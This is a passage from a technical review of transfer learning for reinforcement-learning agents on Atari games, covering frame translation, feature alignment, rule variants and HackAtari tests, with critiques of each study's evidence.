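The first difference was speed. Relative to the ball, a Pong paddle moves faster than the player in Tennis. A Pong agent can wait until the last moment and then hit the ball with the edge of its paddle, but an agent that waits that long in Tennis misses. The experimenters slowed the Pong paddle by applying the agent's chosen action on only some frames and making it do nothing on the others. Pretraining on this slower version did not help the agent learn Tennis any faster than pretraining on normal Pong. They suggest that too many other differences remained. For example, the ball in Tennis follows a slight curve and changes speed with its position, because the picture represents a three-dimensional court. Pretraining on normal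 Pong already helped with Tennis, so this experiment can't explain why transfer failed between other games.

The second explanation was that the two games' goals conflict. In Breakout, keeping the ball in play gives the agent more chances to break bricks, but in Pong, each additional exchange means the opponent has returned the ball and the agent could miss the next one. A Pong agent may have to choose between risky shots, which are hard to return but leave it out of position, and safe shots, which are easy for both sides.

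| | Risky shots | Safe shots |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the Pong opponent misses | 30% | 2% |
| Chance that the agent misses the next ball | 20% | 5% |
| Average points per rally in Pong | +0.36 | −0.42 |
| Average hits per ball in Breakout | 5 | 20 |

With these numbers, an agent trained on Pong learns to take risks that would lose it three quarters of its hits in Breakout. It would have learned this wrong habit even if the translated frames matched perfectly.

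To align the goals, Sobol and colleagues changed Pong's reward to one point each time the ball crossed the middle of the screen away from the agent. In the example, safe shots would then earn 14.5 points per rally and risky ones 2.3, so the agent would prefer the shots that suit Breakout. Pretraining on this version gave the Breakout agent a better start, and the agent reached its final level considerably sooner than agents pretrained on ordinary Pong or trained from scratch. The final score did not improve significantly.

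This supports the explanation, but the new reward also comes much more often than points in Pong. An agent rewarded for every return finds out sooner whether it moved the paddle correctly, so it may have learned to track the ball better regardless of its goal. A fairer comparison would use another frequent reward that encourages short rallies.

The third explanation was overfitting to the source game. Sobol and colleagues trained one agent on both Tennis and Breakout, with the frames of each translated into the style of Pong, and then trained it on real Pong. It reached its final level faster than agents pretrained on either game alone, even though Tennis by itself had given only a temporary lead in Pong. This fits the explanation, because a policy that works in two games can't depend entirely on the peculiarities of one. But they didn't limit source training, so the combined agent may also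 have practised longer. The result is also from only one target game, and adding source games usually made little difference in Guillet and colleagues' distillation experiments.

### Mixing real and translated frames

Continuous data transfer failed in most directions, but a closely related method gave one of the highest transfer ratios in this literature. In *Visual Transfer between Atari Games using Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, Mittel, Munukutla and Yadav moved an A3C agent from Pong to Breakout. They used Sobol and colleagues' translator because training their own took about six hours per pass through the images. The agent started with weights from a trained Pong player. Some of its parallel copies, called workers, then played Breakout, while others played Pong with every frame translated into Breakout's style. All the workers updated the same network.

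The workers playing translated Pong received Pong's rewards, and the researchers again mapped the actions by hand. Moving left or right in Pong became moving left or right in Breakout, with or without the button pressed. Doing nothing and pressing the button both became pressing the button. The table shows the results for different proportions of workers.

| Real to translated workers | Epochs to reach 400 points | Ratio of areas under the learning curve |
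|---|---|---|
| All real, random initial weights | 435 | 1 |
| 3 to 1 | 357 | 1.56 |
| 2 to 1 | 319 | 1.36 |
| 1 to 1 | 746 | 0.38 |
| 1 to 3 | 872 | 0.36 |

The agent learned faster than from scratch when most of the frames were real, but much more slowly when half or more were translated. No mixture improved its initial score, and Mittel and colleagues report that all the agents eventually reached the same level of play. An agent they trained only on translated frames learned little about Breakout, even after more than 300 epochs.

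Mittel and colleagues argue that a minority of translated workers stabilises learning, but the table doesn't isolate the effect of these workers, because the agents in the mixtures started with weights from Pong and the agent in the first row did not. The area also shrinks steadily as the share of translated frames rises, so the best share might be zero. The researchers also fine-tuned a Pong network on real Breakout frames only, after applying the same simplifying steps to both games. That agent also had a higher average score than the agent trained from scratch and finished at a similar level, though its scores rose abruptly and fluctuated. Copying the weights could therefore account for most of the 56% gain.

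The low ratios are hard to interpret too. In the last mixture, only a quarter of the workers played Breakout. If an epoch covers a fixed amount of play by all workers, 872 epochs included only 218 epochs' worth of real Breakout, half of what the agent trained from scratch needed. This failure could then count as a success under Sobol and colleagues' rule of counting only target-game training. Mittel and Munukutla's 2019 version of the paper extends the method to a second pair of games and again reports better performance and stability.

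### Matching features instead of pictures

A translator has to generate every pixel, including many that don't affect play. Adversarial feature alignment instead trains the lower layers of the target agent's network so that their outputs resemble those of the source agent's network.

*Transferring Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Objective and Augmentation*, by Hsu, Shen and Chen, applies this idea to DQN. They divide the network into an encoder F, which turns a frame into features, and a predictor V, which turns features into action values. After training F_S and V_S on the source game, they train a target encoder F_T together with a discriminator D. The discriminator tries to tell from the features which game a frame came from, and the target encoder tries to prevent this:

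L_D = −log D(F_S(s)) − log(1 − D(F_T(t)))

L_F = −log D(F_T(t))

D gives the probability that features come from the source game, so F_T lowers its loss by producing features that look like the source game's. If the two sets of features match, the old predictor V_S might work unchanged on the target game. In the experiments between different games, the agent also learned from the target game's rewards.

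They combined alignment with a simple form of augmentation (altering the training images for variety). During source training, they inverted the colours of 30% of the frames. They chose inversion because it changed the picture more than the noise and grid lines they also tried, but the agent could still learn the game.

The method worked very well when only the picture changed. On Pong with inverted colours, a 2020 version of the paper reports a transfer score of 12% for plain weight reuse and 147% for alignment without augmentation. With augmentation, the score reached the paper's cap of 200%, but that agent had already trained on inverted frames.

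Hsu and colleagues tested transfer between Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders and Demon Attack in all twelve directions. A workshop version of their paper, *利用對抗式目標與資料擴增於深度強化學習間的遷移*, lists the scores at every million steps, averaged over two runs. The averages of those ten scores give rough transfer scores, with Pong measured from −21 to avoid negative numbers. In each cell of the table, the first percentage is for plain weight reuse and the second is for alignment with augmentation.

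| Source | To Pong | To Breakout | To Space Invaders | To Demon Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | – | 127 / 185 | 99 / 106 | 50 / 170 |
| Breakout | 92 / 100 | – | 92 / 102 | 61 / 116 |
| Space Invaders | 96 / 93 | 135 / 182 | – | 95 / 107 |
| Demon Attack | 83 / 101 | 79 / 100 | 94 / 100 | – |

Plain reuse scored below 100% in ten of the twelve directions, though several of those results are too close to 100% for two runs to show a reliable difference. The clearest damage was in Demon Attack after training on Pong. At 10 million steps, the agent with copied weights scored 1,021, while the agent trained from scratch scored 2,154 and the one with alignment and augmentation scored 3,852.

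Alignment removed most of the negative transfer, but the large gains were not concentrated among similar games. Space Invaders helped with Breakout about as much as Pong did, and hardly helped with Demon Attack, even though the two games look alike. On average, the aligned agents scored 123% in the four transfer directions between look-alike games and 121% in the other eight.

If knowledge of the source game caused the gains, similar games should help more. Perhaps matching the features of any trained network gives the target encoder a convenient range of outputs, or the added loss steadies DQN's training. Augmentation also explains part of the benefit from Pong to Breakout and from Pong to Demon Attack, the two directions in which Hsu and colleagues found that it sped up learning.

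### Alignment with a reconstruction loss

Carr and colleagues noticed that when very different games are aligned, the target encoder may discard information about the target frame to make its features resemble the source player's. They therefore trained it as part of an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. The encoder had to produce features that another network could use to redraw the target frame and that a discriminator could not distinguish from the source player's.

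The researchers ran an agent trained on the source game and stored 100,000 outputs of its last hidden layer. They also collected 100,000 frames of the target game from random play. After training the encoder on these two sets, they used its weights to initialize an agent for the target game, adding new, randomly initialized layers for choosing actions and estimating values. All results are averages of five runs.

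When transferred from Breakout to Pong, the agent reached a solution about 800,000 samples sooner than an agent trained from scratch. Its final score was lower, though it still won by about 19 points. During learning, its average game length peaked at around 2,500 frames, compared with 3,500 for the agent trained from scratch. Carr and colleagues suggest that it went straight to a winning strategy without first going through a period of long, even rallies, and that this strategy may be a local optimum. When transferred from Pong to Breakout, the agent needed thousands fewer games to reach a decent score than one trained from scratch, and finished at a similar level.

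Tennis was again a slow target, taking 80 million steps. Training on Pong reduced the number of games the agent needed, while training on Breakout slowed the agent at first, before it suddenly improved. Carr, Chli and Vogiatzis (2019), in a shorter version with the same title, point out that Pong shares its scoring with Tennis, while Breakout shares its vertical orientation. They leave open how to identify the better source in advance.

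They also explain that their agents had no advantage at the start because random top layers produce random moves, even from perfect features. When they instead used the top layers from an agent already trained on Tennis, the new agent learned Tennis much faster, but this requires someone to have already solved the target game.

These experiments lack an important control. An autoencoder trained on 100,000 Breakout frames has to represent the ball, paddle and bricks to redraw them, even if it receives no information from Pong. Carr and colleagues mention autoencoders as a way to give a reinforcement learning network useful initial weights, but they compared their agents only with agents that started from random weights. The gain could therefore come from learning to reconstruct Breakout frames and not from the source game. Training the same autoencoder without the discriminator would show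 which.

### Why matching distributions is not enough

Adversarial training compares collections of frames or features, not individual situations. If the ball is on the left as often as on the right, the discriminator can't detect that a target encoder has swapped the two sides. The old policy then moves the paddle the wrong way, as it also would if a translator mirrored every frame.

The two collections can also differ because the quality of play differs, as in Carr and colleagues' work, where the source features came from a skilled player and the target frames from random play. If the paddle is well placed in 90% of the Pong situations but only 20% of the Breakout ones, the encoder can match the proportions only by representing many badly placed Breakout paddles as well placed.

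These problems are smaller when the two tasks differ only in appearance, because every situation then has a true counterpart. *Visual Transfer for Reinforcement Learning via Wasserstein Domain Confusion* (Roy and Konidaris) aligned features this way across visual changes in 16 games from Procgen, a collection with program-generated levels, and outperformed earlier methods. In Atari, matching by pictures alone can fail even when the change of appearance is simple. *Learning State Correspondence of Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Knowledge Transfer* (Ruman and Guy, 2022) tested translators from Pong to Pong, where the right answer is to leave the frame unchanged. CycleGAN did well at first but then alternated between a good translation and a useless one.

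Ruman and Guy therefore added two losses that depend on how the game works. With G as the translator from target to source and H as its reverse, they are

L_Q = ‖ Q(G(H(s))) − Q(s) ‖

L_M = ‖ F(G(t), a) − G(t′) ‖.

The first requires a source frame s to keep its action values after it is translated to the target game and back. In the second, t′ is the target frame that follows t after action a, and F is a learned model that predicts the next frame of the source game. The second therefore requires a translated sequence to move as the source game would. This rules out a translator that turns each target frame into a realistic source frame from the wrong moment in play.

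With both losses, the old Pong agent could play Pong through the translator. On Pong rotated by 90 degrees, a translator limited to rotating images found the perfect solution, and an ordinary convolutional translator gave the agent a better start than training from scratch. Plain CycleGAN failed, and reusing the old agent without translation was worse than training from scratch. The convolutional translator's images looked nearly perfect, but the agent did clearly worse with them than with the rotation-only translator's. It is therefore risky to stop when the images look right, as Sobol and colleagues do.

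The best settings for rotated Pong included the loss based on movement but gave the action-value loss no weight. The movement loss works here because both versions of Pong follow the same rules. Between Pong and Breakout, it would penalise correct translations, since a model of Pong doesn't predict that a ball will bounce off a brick. Ruman and Guy leave transfer between less similar tasks as an open problem.

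### Actions, rewards and the choice of source

Some later methods learn which actions correspond instead of relying on a person to specify them. *Cross Domain Policy Transfer with Effect Cycle-Consistency* (2024) learns mappings for both situations and actions from unpaired data by requiring that corresponding actions have corresponding effects. Moving the paddle towards the ball in Pong could then be matched with doing the same in Breakout, even though the joystick moves differ. This doesn't resolve the conflict between the games' goals, because actions with the same effect can be worth different amounts.

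Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Domain Policy Optimization via Bellman Consistency and Hybrid Critics*, include the target game's rewards in the search for a mapping. They take the source agent's action values Q, a mapping φ for situations and a mapping ψ for actions, and measure how badly the translated values fit the target task:

error = | Q(φ(s), ψ(a)) − r − γ E[ Q(φ(s′), ψ(a′)) ] |.

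Here r is the reward in the target task, s′ and a′ are the next situation and action, and γ is the discount factor. If the source values were correct for the target, each value would equal the reward plus the discounted value of the next situation and action, and the error would be zero.

Applying this formula to Pong and Breakout shows a conflict between fitting the rewards and matching the pictures, which better pictures cannot remove. Suppose a Pong agent assigns a value of 0.5 to the situations just before and just after a good return. With γ = 0.99 and no reward for the return itself, the error is only 0.005. In Breakout, the corresponding shot breaks a brick and earns a point, which raises the error to 0.995. To reduce the error to zero, the mapping would have to pair the moment after the brick breaks with a Pong situation worth about −0.5, in which the agent is probably about to lose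 the point.

Chen and colleagues' method combines the translated source values with values learned on the target task and adjusts their weights during training, so a poor source need not hold the agent back. They tested it on simulated walking and robot-arm tasks, not on Atari, and they stress that it is hard to know beforehand whether a source will help. Sobol, Hsu and Carr and their colleagues all chose games by apparent similarity, which predicted little about transfer in Hsu and colleagues' matrix. Yi and colleagues instead measure the distance between browser games by their available actions and how the games respond to them, but they calculate it only to analyse results afterwards. Chen and colleagues' error is more directly related to what the agent has to learn, but estimating it requires rewards that the agent can collect only by playing the target game.

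## When the rules of one game change

After a rule change, an agent can recognise everything on the screen and still play badly, because a familiar move has a different effect or earns a different reward. Transfer between two games is a poor test of this, since the games may have little useful knowledge in common. Variants of a single game are a better test. Someone who can play Breakout surely knows something about playing it with a narrower paddle, so a lack of shared knowledge can't explain an agent's failure there.

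### How one changed reward spreads

Suppose an agent passes through three situations, A, B and C, and receives a reward of 1 on leaving C. With a discount factor of 0.9, their values are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. If the final reward changes to −1, the correct values become −0.81, −0.9 and −1. The picture and the effects of the moves are the same as before in A and B, but their old values now have the wrong sign.

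An agent that starts with the old values has to correct them backwards from C. In each round of the table below, it updates its estimate for every situation once, using the estimates from the previous round.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old values | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| After one round | 0.81 | 0.9 | −1 |
| After two rounds | 0.81 | −0.9 | −1 |
| After three rounds | −0.81 | −0.9 | −1 |

An agent that starts with values of zero also needs three rounds, but until then its error at A is 0.81, compared with 1.62 for the agent with the old values. Earlier training can therefore be worse than none. Using several successive rewards in each update, as Rainbow does, shortens the delay. With a neural network, each correction at C also changes the output for similar screens, which may help or may introduce new errors.

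A change in the game's dynamics spreads in the same way. Suppose the final reward is still 1, but a new hazard sends the agent from B back to A half the time. Then

V(B) = 0.9 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × V(A)) and V(A) = 0.9 × V(B),

which gives about 0.76 for B and 0.68 for A. The value of A has fallen from 0.81, although every move at A works as before.

An agent can choose the right moves even when its value estimates are wrong. If the agent could also quit at A for a value of 0, it should still continue with the hazard in place, and should quit only if the final reward is negative. Doubling the reward would double every value but change no decisions. An old policy may therefore work well in a variant even though its value estimates are wrong almost everywhere, and part of fine-tuning then goes to correcting estimates that already led to the right moves.

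Some transfer methods handle only changes in reward. Successor features, for example, separate the prediction of what the agent will encounter from how much reward each encounter brings, so only the second part needs to change when the rewards do. Rusu and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that such methods assume the game's dynamics stay the same, while variants of Atari games often change several things at once.

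### Variants that came with the cartridges

Many Atari cartridges contained more than one version of a game, and players chose between them with the console's difficulty and game-select switches. In 2017, Machado and colleagues introduced a version of the Arcade Learning Environment that let programs use both switches, and proposed the variants as a test of transfer. The game designers had made the variants to challenge people who already knew the basic game, and some manuals recommended learning the basic game first.

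Farebrother and colleagues took up the proposal in 2018 with DQN, using a few variants of four games. They found signs that DQN specialised too much in the version it had trained on, and tested whether regularisation would help. Regularisation is any restriction that discourages a network from fitting the peculiarities of its training data. They used two common kinds:

- Dropout sets a random selection of the network's units to zero at each training step, so that the network can't depend on any single unit.
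- Weight decay, or ℓ2 regularisation, adds λ Σ w² to the training loss, which penalises large weights.

Dropout and L2 regularisation are routine in image recognition but were rare in deep reinforcement learning. Farebrother and colleagues found that they helped DQN learn more general features, and that fine-tuning those features on a variant of the game took considerably less play than before. The result suggests that a suitably regularised DQN can transfer both with and without further training.

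Weight decay is fairly directly connected to the failures in Gamrian and Goldberg's altered Breakout. Ordinary training leaves a weight at its random initial value if its input is always zero. With a decay coefficient of λ and a learning rate of η, each update multiplies that weight by (1 − 2ηλ). If 2ηλ is one in a million, a million updates shrink the weight to 37% of its initial size, so an object that appears at that input for the first time disturbs the network less. But weight decay can't teach the network a new rule, and a network that doesn't respond to an unfamiliar object also won't respond to one that kills the player.

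### Seventy-two versions of three games

Rusu and colleagues wanted whole sets of variants instead of a selection, so that their own choices could not bias the results. They used every variant of Space Invaders, Breakout and Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses ten lanes of traffic. The designers had built these variants by combining a few changes:

| Game | Changes | Variants |
|---|---|---|
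| Space Invaders | Wider player's cannon, moving shields, zigzagging bombs, faster bombs, invisible invaders (each on or off) | 32 |
| Breakout | Normal or narrower paddle; three sets of rules; plain play, a steerable ball, a ball the player can catch, or invisible bricks | 24 |
| Freeway | A hit knocks the chicken back one lane or to the kerb; four traffic densities; constant or random vehicle speeds | 16 |

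Breakout has three sets of rules. Under the standard rules, the player has to clear two walls of bricks. In Timed Breakout, the player has to clear one wall as fast as possible. In Breakthru, the ball passes through bricks instead of bouncing off them, so it speeds up and scores points quickly. Keeping the ball in play still makes sense in Breakthru, but the ball's path after it hits a brick is different.

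For each variant, the researchers trained experts from scratch for 200 million steps. Their agent was Rainbow-IQN, which keeps several parts of Rainbow but predicts the distribution of future rewards with a more flexible method. They gave it all 18 joystick actions in every variant so that its output layer kept the same size and meaning. They expressed transfer as a percentage of the score of experts trained on the target variant.

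This scale allows for differences in scoring and difficulty, but 100% does not mean perfect play. Experts trained on Timed Breakout scored surprisingly low, even though the ball and paddle behave as they do in the default game and the screen just shows the time instead of the score. Agents trained on the default game sometimes beat these experts without any practice on the variant, so higher scores were possible than the experts reached with the same amount of training.

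The effect of a change also depended on the game. Agents learned much less in Space Invaders when the invaders were invisible, but they did about as well in Breakout with invisible bricks as with visible ones. The Breakout result seems reasonable, since a player can survive by watching only the ball.

### Separating the effects of combined changes

A single variant can include up to five changes, so comparing scores directly doesn't show which change lowered the score. Rusu and colleagues therefore used analysis of variance (ANOVA), which divides the differences between scores into parts due to each change, to combinations of changes, and to chance.

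Suppose a default player averages 1,000 points in Space Invaders, 800 with faster bombs and 700 with invisible invaders. If the two effects add up, the score with both changes should be 500. If it is 100 instead, the 400-point shortfall is an interaction, meaning that each change does more harm when the other is present. The player may cope with invisible invaders when the bombs are slow, or with fast bombs when it can see the invaders, but not with both changes at once.

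For each effect, ANOVA gives F, the ratio of the variation associated with that effect to the variation between runs under identical conditions. Chance alone would give an F of around 1. The table lists F separately for the scores of experts trained on each variant and of default players who had never practised on it.

| Game and change | Experts trained on the variant | Default players, zero-shot |
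|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders: wider cannon | 116 | 319 |
| Space Invaders: invisible invaders | 1,001 | 208 |
| Space Invaders: faster bombs | 314 | 251 |
| Space Invaders: moving shields | 126 | 117 |
| Space Invaders: zigzagging bombs | 12 | 7 |
| Breakout: rules | 1,369 | 477 |
| Breakout: extras | 180 | 178 |
| Breakout: narrower paddle | 56 | 182 |
| Freeway: traffic density | 454 | 1,524 |
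| Freeway: vehicle speeds | 91 | 212 |
| Freeway: kerb or one lane | 1.4 | 16 |

Interactions were statistically significant in all three games, both for learning and for transfer. Almost every individual change also had a significant effect. The exceptions were the penalty for being hit in Freeway, which had no detectable effect on learning from scratch, and zigzagging bombs in Space Invaders, whose effect on zero-shot scores was not significant after correcting for the number of tests.

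The two columns differ for Space Invaders, where invisible invaders had the clearest effect on learning but the wider cannon had the clearest effect on transfer. An agent can learn to play well with a wide cannon, but one trained only with a narrow cannon will presumably stop the wide one too close to falling bombs. The two cannons differ by a few pixels on the screen. A frame translator like Gamrian and Goldberg's would make the problem worse, because it would show the agent the narrow cannon while the game still registered hits on the wide one.

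The F values are inflated because the researchers kept only the best three runs for each variant. Those runs resemble one another more than three random runs would, which makes the variation within groups look small. The zero-shot analysis also used raw scores, so a change that makes the game harder for every player lowers the scores even if the default player's knowledge transfers perfectly. The comparison with each variant's own experts is better evidence of how well that knowledge transfers.

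By that comparison, zero-shot transfer was substantial but very uneven. It was highest in Breakout, where a default player occasionally beat the variant's experts, but in most variants of all three games the experts did better.

### Ten million steps of fine-tuning

Rusu and colleagues next trained the default players on each variant for 10 million steps, a twentieth of the training that the variant's own experts had received. They compared the resulting scores with the default players' zero-shot scores and with those of agents trained from scratch for 10 million steps. Fine-tuning beat both in most variants.

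Both comparisons are necessary because a fine-tuned agent's score might come entirely from what it could do before fine-tuning, or from how easy the variant is to learn in 10 million steps. In Freeway and to some extent in Breakout, agents trained from scratch reached a respectable level in that time, which leaves less room for transfer to help.

This result is much better than most of those between different titles, and it agrees with Malagón and colleagues' results for modes of Space Invaders and Freeway. Transfer still saves training steps when the source training is counted. One default player can serve as the starting point for all 31 other variants of Space Invaders, so its 200 million steps average about 6.5 million per variant. With 10 million steps of fine-tuning, the total is about 16.5 million per variant, compared with 200 million for an expert, although the fine-tuned player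 often does not reach the expert's level.

### The default game was often not the best source

The default game that a manual may recommend to beginners might not be the best preparation for an agent. Rusu and colleagues had the expert for each variant of a game play every other variant without further training. For many targets, especially those with several changes, the best source was a variant other than the default.

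In Freeway, agents transferred strongly between variants that differed only in how far a collision knocks the chicken back. A good agent avoids cars under either rule, so it rarely encounters the changed rule. The correct values still differ wherever a collision is possible, but the best moves are apparently much the same.

The researchers then compared several ways to choose a source. Picking one of the three best other experts at random for each game played gave a median score over 40% of the level of the target's own experts in all three titles, which was better than always using the default player. Picking at random from all the other experts was worse than using the default player in Breakout, so having many trained players helps little without a way to choose among them.

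That 40% is close to the best that choosing among existing players could achieve, because the researchers identified the top three by their scores on the target itself. Training the 31 other Space Invaders experts also takes 6.2 billion steps, not counting the search over settings. The result mainly shows that the set contained useful policies that starting from the default game missed.

### Training on several variants first

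An agent can train on several variants of a game together instead of on a single source. Taiga, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Multi-Task Pretraining and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, did this with IMPALA, an actor-critic method in which many copies of the agent play in parallel and a central learner corrects for their slightly outdated policies. They pretrained the agent on some of a game's modes and difficulty settings, then fine-tuned it on held-out ones. Using variants of the same game limited the interference that often occurs when a network learns very different games.

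Taiga and colleagues found that, with the total amount of pretraining data fixed, agents trained on more variants generalised better, even though they had less practice on each. With a budget of 200 million frames, for example, an agent trained on ten variants would get only 20 million frames of each. A likely reason is that an agent trained on one variant can rely on anything that never changes there, such as the bomb speed, while an agent trained on several has to use more of the information on the screen.

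The advantage of training on more variants could last through 200 million frames of fine-tuning, the usual length of a full training run. An earlier workshop version of the paper reports that it could even be larger then than before fine-tuning. This is unusual, because in most transfer experiments an early lead shrinks as the agent trained from scratch catches up. Zero-shot scores can therefore underestimate what an agent gained from its earlier training, because its features may be useful even if the policy built on them fails in the new variant.

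Network size mattered more as the number of variants grew. Small networks remain popular for Atari because they are sufficient for one game, but Taiga and colleagues found that larger networks for the policy and value estimates were critical for good performance with many variants. One plausible reason is that two variants can show nearly identical screens but require different value estimates, so the network needs enough capacity to detect the few details that distinguish them. *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical* (2025) also reports that transfer to new tasks improved with both network size and the number of pretraining tasks.

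Guillet and colleagues saw little benefit from adding source games, but their sources were different games from the target. When every source is a version of the target game, each additional source is likely to add something relevant.

### Making the games easier

Most of the designers' variants are harder than the default game, so an agent may score lower either because it learned the wrong thing or because the variant is more difficult. Delfosse and colleagues' tool HackAtari can remove much of this doubt by making games easier. If an agent understands the game, its score should stay the same or rise in an easier version.

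Since the games' source code is not public, HackAtari changes the numbers in the emulated console's memory while a game is running. *HackAtari* (2024) introduced 50 variations on 16 games, and by 2025 the collection had more than 224 variations on 33 games. In one version of Pong, the tool reads the ball's horizontal speed from memory. Whenever the ball is moving towards the agent, the tool keeps writing the opponent's previous position back into memory, so the opponent stands still. The agent's task of hitting the ball is unchanged.

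Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues tested agents on 17 games and compared them with human players on 15. The agents had trained on the original games, mostly for 200 million frames, and had no practice on the variations. The human players, who were not professional gamers, each practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes and its variation for another 15. The analysis includes 128 of the 160 participants and excludes those who stopped playing or had technical problems.

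The table gives average scores on the original game and the variation. The last column is the score from playing random moves on the variation.

| Game and change | People | PPO | IMPALA | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, cars stand still | 18 → 36 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 0.5 |
| Pong, opponent stands still after its shot | −15 → −12 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −21 |
| Kangaroo, no enemies or coconuts | 460 → 2,431 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 0 |
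| Seaquest, no enemies | 2,626 → 12,192 | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 | 0 |
| River Raid, firing only when unavoidable | 2,407 → 13,223 | 16,186 → 933 | 17,421 → 1,656 | 520 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved three pixels | 238 → 287 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 126 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 997 → 674 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 202 |

People improved on 13 of the 15 games. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist, where the variation adds police cars that constantly chase the player but also rewards robberies more. They did clearly worse in the new Ms. Pac-Man maze, but still lost a smaller share of their score there than any of the agents did.

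To compare changes across games, the researchers first subtract the score of random play:

change = [ (variation − random) − (original − random) ] / | original − random |,

with a separate random score for each version. In Pong, random play scores about −20.6 in both versions. People therefore gained about 55%, while PPO lost 85% and IMPALA lost 10%. The measure says nothing about who plays better. In Space Invaders, for example, PPO lost points when the shields moved and people gained some, but PPO still scored four times as much.

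IMPALA's results in Pong and Freeway are exceptions. The agent lost more than half of its performance in 10 of the 15 games, and the other pixel-based agents generally did worse.

### What the agents may have relied on

The Pong result may arise because the agent learned to return shots by watching the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. The opponent follows the ball up and down, so its paddle is a good guide to the ball's height, and training doesn't favor watching the ball itself. Maps of which parts of the screen influence the agent don't show which one it relies on, because they highlight the ball and both paddles.

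The agent has also never seen a motionless opponent, and this alone could disturb a network that does track the ball. A better test would keep the opponent's paddle moving but put it at the wrong height, and check whether the agent's paddle follows it. Whatever the cause, a large drop in score isn't inevitable. PPO agents that saw the game through object masks scored 18 in ordinary Pong and still reached 12 against the motionless opponent, although they could see it just as well. Their shorter training, only 40 million frames, might explain some of the difference.

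In Kangaroo, the player's goal is to climb to her joey, but she also gets points for punching monkeys. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues report that agents put killing enemies ahead of the rescue. Removing the monkeys makes the climb safe but also removes those agents' source of points. The game becomes easier for a person, but for such an agent the change is closer to a new reward function, and the values it learned are wrong from the first screen. The same may be true of Seaquest without enemies. People scored 12,192 in that version, so plenty of points were still available, but the agents could not find them without further learning. Sobol and colleagues' experiment with Pong's rewards had already suggested that an agent can be good at one game and have the wrong habits for the next.

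Freeway with stationary cars needs another explanation, because crossing the road is still the only way to score. If an agent that always takes its highest-rated action waits for a gap, the next screen looks the same, so it waits again. In the tests, the value-based agents took a random action only once in a thousand decisions, or around twice in a 136-second game of about 2,040 decisions. In the original game, moving traffic would soon have changed the screen and ended the wait.

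This would explain why where the cars stopped mattered so much. In a second version of the variation, the cars stop at the edge of the screen. PPO scored 39 in this version and IMPALA only 11, whereas IMPALA had scored higher than PPO with the cars stopped elsewhere. If PPO could not cross a road with stationary cars, it should have failed in both versions.

Some simplifications also raised agents' scores. When the flying enemies in Star Gunner stood still, DQN's score rose from 59,269 to 235,031 and IMPALA's from 166,881 to 878,106. The old strategy still earned points, and it earned more because the targets were easier. The failures are therefore less universal than the paper's claim of a systematic inability to adapt suggests.

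### How fair the comparison with people is

Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues conclude that agents which match human scores do not necessarily reason about a game as people do. The table supports this well for the fixed policies they tested. But the people could learn during their 15 minutes on the variation, while the agents could not. That is 54,000 frames, which is very little training data for a deep learning agent but enough for a person to notice that the opponent has stopped moving.

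People always played the original game for about half an hour before the variation, so some of their improvement may be further learning. Comparing them with a second group that played the original game throughout would show how much. The averages are also imprecise because each game had only eight or nine players. In Frostbite, where the variation lines up the ice floes and holds them still, the average score rose from 1,373 (95% confidence interval 167 to 2,834) to 7,540 (1,369 to 15,306), but the intervals overlap.

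The closest equivalent for agents would be to let them train on the variation and measure how soon they recover, as Rusu and colleagues did with the designers' variants. Agents would almost certainly need more than 54,000 frames, but they might still learn much faster than from scratch. A score of zero in Kangaroo shows that the old policy has failed, but what the network learned about ladders and platforms may still be useful.

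It is also unclear why IMPALA lost less than the others. The paper credits how IMPALA collects experience and corrects for outdated policies, but IMPALA also has a more complex network than the standard DQN design. Comparing it with PPO could help separate the two explanations if both used the same network. However, the main text says PPO used the standard design, while the appendix describes an IMPALA-style one.

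## How training on the first game affects later learning

Reusing a network can fail even on the game it has already learned. Tyo and Lipton found this in River Raid, and Sabatelli and Geurts found it in Catch. The picture, rules and rewards hadn't changed, so differences between games can't explain these failures, and part of the problem must lie in the network. Training on the first game determines which features the network contains and can also reduce its ability to learn new ones.

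### Features for values and features for actions

Which features a network learns depends partly on what it has to output. Suppose an agent moves on a grid of two by two squares and receives a reward of 1 for reaching the top right square. With a discount factor of 0.9, the other squares have these values:

| Square | Best move | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom left | Up or right | 0.9 |
| Top left | Right | 1 |
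| Bottom right | Up | 1 |

If someone flips the grid along the diagonal from bottom left to top right and also swaps "up" with "right" and "down" with "left", the task stays exactly the same. Top left and bottom right are therefore equivalent in the structure of the task, although they need different moves. The technical name for this kind of equivalence is an MDP homomorphism. It requires a mapping g of situations and actions that preserves both the rewards and the probabilities of what happens next:

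r(s, a) = r(g(s), g(a)) and P(s′ | s, a) = P(g(s′) | g(s), g(a)).

A second way to group squares, called policy symmetry, is by the move the agent makes from them. The bottom left and bottom right squares belong together if the agent goes up from both, even though their values differ.

In *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) trained DQN and PPO on a maze that requires six correct left-or-right choices, using the same network design apart from the output layers. They measured how similar each network's features were for every pair of positions. DQN had similar features for positions that were equivalent in the structure of the maze, while PPO had similar features for positions with the same best move.

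This fits what each method learns. DQN estimates values, which are equal in equivalent positions, while PPO mainly adjusts the probabilities of actions. Only 5% of the pairs with the same best move were also equivalent in structure, so the two groupings overlap too little to explain the difference. The methods also collect their training data differently. To test whether this mattered, the researchers added a third agent, Deep SARSA, which estimates values like DQN but learns only from its current play, like PPO. Its features resembled DQN's, which is good evidence that the learning objective causes the difference.

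The evidence from Atari is weaker. In Pong, a screen and its top-to-bottom mirror image are roughly equivalent. DQN's features were only slightly more similar for these pairs than for random pairs, and PPO's were no more similar. PPO grouped screens by action, but only near the end of the network.

### Transfer with DQN and PPO

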